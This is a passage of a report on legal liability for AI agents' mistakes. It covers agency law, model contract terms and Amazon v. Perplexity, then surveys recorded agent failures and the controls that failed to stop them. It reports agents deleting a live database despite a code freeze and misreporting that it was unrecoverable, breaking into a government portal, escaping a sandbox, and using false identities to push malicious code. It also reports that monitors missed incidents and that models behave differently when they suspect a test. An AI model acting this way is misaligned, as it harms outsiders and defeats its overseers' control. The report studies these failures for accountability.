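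The shopper has a reasonable argument for the larger sum, because the agent asked for something in return and the shopper did it. In common-law countries, a bare promise of money that the retailer doesn't owe would be harder to enforce as a contract. The distinction between the two claims isn't entirely clear, since Moffatt received roughly the discount the chatbot had described.

The decision came from a tribunal hearing a small claim, and it doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because almost any shopper would find it absurd if a company could deny responsibility for its own website.

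### Apparent authority

Lawyers disagree about whether to reach such results through *agency law*, the rules for when one person (the *agent*) acts on behalf of another (the *principal*). Under *apparent authority*, an agent can bind the principal even when it exceeds the principal's private instructions, if the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

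If the retailer privately tells an employee at its refund desk never to approve more than $1,000, and the employee promises a shopper $1,200, the retailer will probably have to honour the promise. The retailer chose the employee and put them at the desk, and the shopper had no way to discover the instruction. It seems fair to treat an AI agent on the retailer's refund page the same way. The Australian law firm Thomson Geer observes that outsiders may reasonably assume an AI agent is authorised, even though it has no legal personality.

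This approach has a built-in exception for limits the shopper knows about. If the refund page clearly states that only staff can approve refunds above $1,000, a shopper who has read it can't reasonably believe that the agent may approve $1,200, so the limit protects the retailer.

But the doctrine was made for human agents. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* says US law has not settled who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. The law firm expects courts to choose among several existing frameworks, including agency law and product liability.

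### The agent as an instrument

Deborah DeMott, a scholar of agency law, rejects the idea that an AI agent is an agent in the legal sense. DeMott describes agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". DeMott was the sole reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a summary that US courts often consult. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews DeMott's forthcoming article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*.

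Legal agency requires two persons who both consent to it, and the agent may have to pay for losses it causes. An AI agent cannot legally consent and has no assets to pay with. DeMott warns that applying only the convenient parts of agency law to AI could separate the law's terms from the rules that give them meaning.

If the agent is an instrument, its $1,200 message is the retailer's own message, like a price on the retailer's website, so the question of whether the agent had authority does not arise. The retailer could still argue that the message was a mistake and that the shopper knew it.

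According to Mik's review, DeMott thinks that apparent authority, a doctrine of agency law, could still provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a tool to outsiders as if it had authority. Mik disagrees for two reasons. The doctrine may be redundant, because the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway. It also requires the outsider to see two entities, and a person dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website may see only Amazon.

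For the $1,200 promise, the two approaches mostly lead to the same place:

| Situation | Apparent authority | Agent as an instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shopper never heard of the $1,000 ceiling | The promise probably binds the retailer | The promise probably binds the retailer |
| The shopper read a clear notice of the ceiling | No reasonable belief in the agent's authority | The shopper probably knew that the message was a mistake |
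| The shopper tricked the agent | No reasonable belief in the agent's authority | The shopper knew about the error or caused it |
| The shopper saw no separate agent, only the retailer's website | The doctrine may not apply | The promise probably binds the retailer |

The instrument view fits the refund agent better because it also covers the last case and doesn't depend on how human the agent seems. But it doesn't make the private ceiling any more effective against an honest shopper.

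The approaches differ more over what the retailer is treated as knowing. Under agency law, a principal often counts as knowing important facts its agent knows. If 40 shoppers told the refund agent that a kettle had started smoking, a court could treat the retailer as aware of the danger even if no employee had read the complaints. DeMott suggests this rule could simplify litigation but also sees the risk to companies. Mik urges caution because the doctrine concerns knowledge in human brains, and "knowledge" in a model's internal weights is difficult to extract. That objection is less convincing in the kettle example because the complaints would be in the retailer's records.

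### Model terms for businesses

Businesses that deal with each other regularly can agree in advance who bears the risk of an agent's unexpected action, without waiting for courts or legislators. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses for this purpose. The European Law Institute (ELI), an organisation that works on improving European law, is developing the terms with UNCITRAL. The institute had not yet approved the draft of May 28, 2026.

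Suppose the retailer also has an agent that buys stock. It may order up to 200 kettles at a time from a wholesaler, at $40 each. One night it orders 2,000, which costs $80,000 instead of $8,000. The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

| Option | An outcome is unexpected if it | The order for 2,000 kettles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Unexpected if the contract with the wholesaler contains the 200 limit |
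| B | Was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Depends on past orders, the season and similar facts |
| C | Departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in line with the contract | Unexpected if the retailer had set its agent's limit at 200 |

Option A is the clearest for both sides, because the wholesaler can read the limit and reject a larger order. Under option C, the wholesaler may have to trust the retailer's account of its settings. Option C also wouldn't help the retailer if an employee had typed 2,000 into the settings, because the agent would have done what its settings allowed. Under another draft term, each party promises that its settings match the contract, so the retailer would then be in breach.

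The parties then choose what follows from an unexpected outcome. The basic rule is that whoever uses the agent bears the legal effects of its actions. The draft offers four ways to soften it:

- **Option A:** an unexpected outcome doesn't bind the user.
- **Option B:** the user can object promptly, and both parties review the action and may agree to release the user.
- **Option C:** the user must promptly give notice that it rejects the action, but may choose to accept it instead.
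- **Option D:** the user must promptly give notice that it rejects the action, and otherwise remains bound.

Option B gives the retailer little more than a right to ask, since the wholesaler can refuse. Options C and D could be too generous to the retailer, which can keep the 2,000 kettles and gain $20,000 if the market price rises from $40 to $50, or reject them if the price falls. The parties could reduce this problem by defining "promptly" as, say, four hours.

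Under these terms, a limit binds another business because that business has agreed to it. The draft acknowledges that the terms don't bind outsiders. It focuses on contracts between businesses because consumer terms would need changes to comply with the law on unfair terms. A platform operator can bind more parties by putting similar terms in its agreement with every user, but the retailer's ordinary shoppers would still not be bound.

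### Terms that outsiders set

Merchants and platforms also write terms, usually to protect themselves. The US retailer Target treats purchases made by a shopper's authorised AI agent as authorised by the shopper. Under these terms, a shopper who told the agent to spend no more than $300 is still bound if it spends $500, although consumer law may provide some protection.

Companies can be in the same position as that shopper. If the refund agent accepts a courier's online terms, the retailer will struggle to reject them. If the supplier's contract has a rule against accepting such terms, the retailer may have a claim against the supplier, but the courier never saw that rule.

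Some platforms want to keep agents out altogether. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. It sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, which both forbid unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction, which restrained Perplexity while the case continued.

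On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court treated the assistant as a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.

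Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even when users had shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The judges in the Amazon case didn't find it a close match. An agent that logs in from its supplier's servers might be closer to the facts of *Power Ventures*, so suppliers shouldn't assume the new ruling covers every design.

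Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10. The case is back in the trial court, which has not yet reached a final judgment.

The ruling fits DeMott's view of an agent as an instrument, but it concerns one word in two computer-crime laws, not who is bound by a contract. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. The ruling also creates a risk for customers, because if the user is the one who accesses a website, a platform whose terms forbid agents may pursue the user instead of the supplier.

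### Making a private limit public

A private limit can stop a payment and support a claim against the supplier, but it can't take away the rights of a shopper who had no way of knowing about it. The retailer's best protection is to tell shoppers about the limit before they rely on a promise, with a notice such as "Our assistant can't approve refunds above $1,000. A member of staff must confirm anything larger by email."

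The notice should appear in the conversation, because hardly anyone opens linked terms. In *Moffatt*, the airline lost despite a link to the correct policy. Ordinary software could add the notice whenever a shopper asks about an order worth more than $1,000, so that its appearance doesn't depend on the model's output. The retailer could also hold any message that mentions a refund above that amount until an employee has read it. Even a clear notice wouldn't reduce a refund that the retailer owes under the terms of the sale or consumer law.

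If the agent still promises too much, the retailer will often do better to pay than to fight the claim, because a lawyer could easily cost more than a $1,200 refund. It makes sense to honour promises that an honest shopper would have believed and to contest absurd ones, such as $12,000 for a $1,200 television.

### Rulings that would settle the rest

The most useful ruling would come from an appeals court in a case like the television one, where an agent exceeds a secret limit and an honest customer relies on its promise. If the court treated the promise as a contract, the retailer would owe $1,200. If it treated the promise only as carelessly given information, the retailer might owe $60 and have to return the television. A second case, with a clear notice in the conversation, would test how far companies can protect themselves against consumers' claims.

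Courts also need to decide whose knowledge counts when two language-model agents make a deal that no person has read. For deterministic programs, the court in *Quoine* looked at what the programmer knew. For a language model, a court might consider what the person who set the agent's goal knew, or ask what a reasonable person would have noticed. Under the second approach, a company could more easily undo an absurd deal, but it would also have to watch for absurd deals in its own favour.

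## What recorded failures show about each kind of control

A court can decide who pays for an agent's mistake, but records of real failures are better evidence of which control would have prevented it. For each failure, it helps to know what limit existed, where it was written, whether software enforced it, who noticed the problem and how fast, and who bore the loss.

### Knight Capital's runaway orders

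One of the most expensive cases predates today's language models. Knight Capital, a US brokerage, used an automated router to send share orders to stock exchanges. On August 1, 2012, orders for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange triggered a known coding defect. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading, it sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212. Knight lost about $460 million.

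The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that Knight had set capital thresholds and had a tool for monitoring its risk. But the tool wasn't linked to the software that sent the orders, according to Quimbee's summary of the case for law students. Crossing a threshold therefore didn't stop the orders, which continued while technicians looked for the fault. Staff had also received dozens of error messages before the market opened and hadn't acted on them. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a dashboard that turns red at $5,000 while the agent keeps paying refunds.

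Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this. The SEC's market access rule, in effect since 2011, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, their controls must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed pre-set credit and capital limits. The checks must happen before an order reaches the market. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* adds that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

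Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so avoiding such a loss was a much stronger reason to build proper controls than avoiding the penalty. The written rule didn't protect the firm because nobody had connected the limit to the orders.

Knight's router is comparable to AI agents in speed and scale. Like the refund agent, it acted faster than people could review its work, and most of the harm came from the combined orders rather than from any single one. The comparison is weaker once a control blocks the system. The router repeated one fault, so a fixed cap would have stopped it, whereas a blocked agent may look for a way around the cap. Knight also ran its own router and lost its own money, so it had no supplier to dispute the loss with.

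### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI assistant. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the assistant should change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the assistant still had the access it needed to violate it.

Lemkin discovered the deletion while working with the assistant, which wrongly replied that the data could not be recovered. An ordinary rollback restored it, so Lemkin mainly lost time. Replit's chief executive apologised and offered a refund.

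The company then changed its software so that the assistant would work on a separate development database instead of the live one. With separate databases, a mistaken deletion during development destroys only test data. A more strongly worded freeze would have been quicker to introduce, but the assistant could have ignored that too.

### OpenAI's published cases

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The company rated two of the four newest cases "critical", but it didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

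The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

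Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff saw the email | 84 |
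| September 15 | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 88 |

The agent was pursuing the same research task when it approached both organisations. It failed at the institute and succeeded at the portal, probably because their defences differed and not because of anything OpenAI had told it. This supports having a separate cap at the retailer's payment provider.

The dates also show how much slow detection can cost. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, rather than from an alert on the day it happened. At $5,000 a day, 54 days of unnoticed refund fraud would cost the retailer $270,000.

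A clause like the GSA's 72-hour notice rule would not have helped Services Australia, because the agent was working for OpenAI and Services Australia was not the customer. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about how long disclosure took, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). Services Australia's staff had to investigate and repair the portal regardless of the terms of OpenAI's contracts.

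A second OpenAI case shows that limits in software can fail too. In July 2026, the company disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had restricted internet access in the test environment, but the agent got out of it. The agent also accessed accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

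Hugging Face announced the attack the week before OpenAI did. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face's own AI was integral to detecting and investigating it. After the containment failed, the next control was the victim's monitoring.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own in July 2026. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

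AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to invited organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

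Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. AISI explains that such instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the intended limits. But agents sometimes went outside those limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge within them.

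The behaviour began on July 25, but general security monitoring did not flag unusual traffic until the morning of July 28. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI accepts that live monitoring of the test could have caught the behaviour sooner. It also concedes that in several cases safety depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It has since been building finer network access controls, as well as live monitoring that can block an action.

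### Telling a model its limits

A natural response is to give the agent the missing instruction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how well that would have worked in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's earlier work with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts to it, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet access.

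Researchers added to the summary as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it returned to the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 statements in the summary.

The researchers then added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The ban cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, although with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers point out that such a ban would more often appear in the main instructions than in a summary. A model might follow it more reliably in the main instructions.

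If the refund agent would otherwise try to exceed its $1,000 ceiling 50 times a month, and a written ban prevented the same 88% of attempts, six would remain. At $1,200 each, they would cost the retailer $7,200. A policy check would refuse all 50, provided that every payment had to go through it. The real figures for refunds may be very different, because AISI was testing models on hacking challenges with their filters off, but the check would still stop more attempts than the ban if the model disobeyed the ban even rarely.

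Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
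| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 may overstate the improvement, because Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a safety test, and they may behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fake.

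The models' reasons for stopping are more useful to a customer. When Opus 5 held back, its main stated reason was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. For Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's clean record may therefore be due more to obstacles than to restraint, and the researchers warn that such models could attack more often where attacking is easier. A model's stated reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to its behaviour, but this finding supports putting practical obstacles in an agent's way.

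The gap between the instructions and the software was even wider in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Every prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the internet open. The false statement may have done harm, because it gave the models a reason to treat any website they reached as part of the simulation. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

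The models in those incidents also responded differently to new information. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with clues that the target hadn't authorised an attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. This is another reason to retest an agent whenever its model changes.

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The software that approves actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was testing its own products on incidents it had already studied, so a new kind of incident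 would be a harder test.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Limit, and where it was | Did software enforce it? | Who noticed, and when | Who bore the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Capital thresholds, in a monitoring tool | No, the tool couldn't stop orders | Knight's staff, while orders continued | Knight, about $460 million |
| Replit, 2025 | Code freeze, in the user's instructions | No | The user, while working with the assistant | The user, mostly in time |
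| OpenAI and Medicare, 2026 | No limit on the agent reported; the portal had its own access controls | Yes at the portal, but the agent got in | OpenAI, up to 54 days later | Services Australia, in staff time |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Restricted internet access, in the test environment | Yes, but the agent got out | Hugging Face, before OpenAI's announcement | Hugging Face and other outside services |
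| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | "No internet access", in the prompt | No, the internet was open | Anthropic, in later searches of its records | Outside organisations |
| UK institute, 2026 | None on deceiving people or on this use of the internet | No | AISI's general monitoring, within about three days | Outsiders, in time; no lasting harm found |

In the Knight, Replit and Anthropic cases, somebody had written down a limit or restriction that no software enforced. These cases are the best evidence for policy checks. The Hugging Face case shows the risk of relying on a single barrier, especially with an agent that can write and run its own programs.

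Detection times varied widely. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of an alert, while one of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026 and came to light only in August. Speed matters less when the possible damage is limited. Knight had no such limit, so if its losses had built up evenly, it would have lost about $50 million even if someone had halted the router after five minutes.

Contracts play almost no part in these records. In the four cases from 2026, most of the injured parties were outsiders who had no say in the terms governing the agent's use. Lemkin did have a contract with Replit, but the company offered the refund without his having to bring a claim. Warranties and indemnities may still be useful, but companies usually settle such claims in private, so the public record offers very little evidence about how often customers recover their losses.

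### What a list of failures leaves out

Published failures are cases that some control didn't prevent, so they can make an effective control look unreliable. Suppose a retailer's policy check blocks 990 of 1,000 attempts to refund too much. The ten that get through may become public, but the 990 blocked attempts will be recorded only in the retailer's logs.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Forlini (2026) explains in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI's cases in September were the first under a new disclosure framework. But Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI agents running a message board on a German wiki, which the company apparently chose not to disclose. The wiki's moderators were deleting the pages in June. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found out and shut the agents down,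 because the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company.

Any failure rate also depends heavily on what the agents were doing:

| Records examined | Runs with a serious or unauthorised action | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search, of tests that might have had internet access | 6 of about 141,000 | About 1 in 24,000 |
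| Anthropic's wider search, including many tests unrelated to hacking | 7 of about 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because AISI counted any action outside the test's scope, while Anthropic looked for break-ins of similar severity. The first search also missed an incident that Anthropic found later. A supplier could still truthfully quote the last figure, and a critic the first. Neither figure provides much information about refunds.

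The public record also covers some organisations much better than others. The 2026 cases all come from AI developers and a government institute, which keep detailed transcripts and often test models with the normal safeguards off. A retailer may never find out that its agent paid 40 bad claims. AISI notes that its test conditions don't reflect how companies release these models to the public, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. However, customers most need figures for ordinary use.

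Early explanations can be wrong as well. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe that real targets were part of a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Giving the agents correct information would have been a good remedy if they had simply been misinformed, but it looks much weaker after the later findings, at least for Mythos 5.

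### The data that would settle the question

Customers would need to report the agents' successes and near misses as well as their failures. For each agent and each month, the most useful figures would be:

- the number of tool calls, and how many of them moved money, changed records or contacted outsiders
- how many calls each control blocked or held, and how many of those people later judged to be harmful
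- how many out-of-bounds actions got through, including those that staff found only by checking a random sample
- the time from each action to the first alert, and from the alert to the stop
- the loss, and how much the customer, the supplier, an insurer and outsiders each paid

The random sample is essential because a company with poor monitoring would otherwise appear to have the safest agent. Insurers are in a good position to collect loss figures, since they see claims that never become public. They could publish totals without naming customers.

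Even these figures wouldn't prove which control worked, because careful companies probably use several at once. A controlled trial would be more convincing. A supplier could randomly assign complaints to two versions of the refund agent. Both would have the limits in their instructions, but only one would have a policy check to enforce them. To keep the risk small, the trial could use a test copy of the payment system and old complaints, with some attacks mixed in. If the version without the check broke a limit in 0.1% of complaints and the version with it in 0.01%, running 10,000 complaints through each would produce about ten breaches and one breach, respectively.

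The same trial could compare different kinds of monitoring by recording how much money the agent paid out under each before somebody stopped it. Contracts are harder to test this way because their effect depends on how suppliers behave over months or years. Researchers could instead check whether suppliers fix faults faster after they accept liability for breaches.
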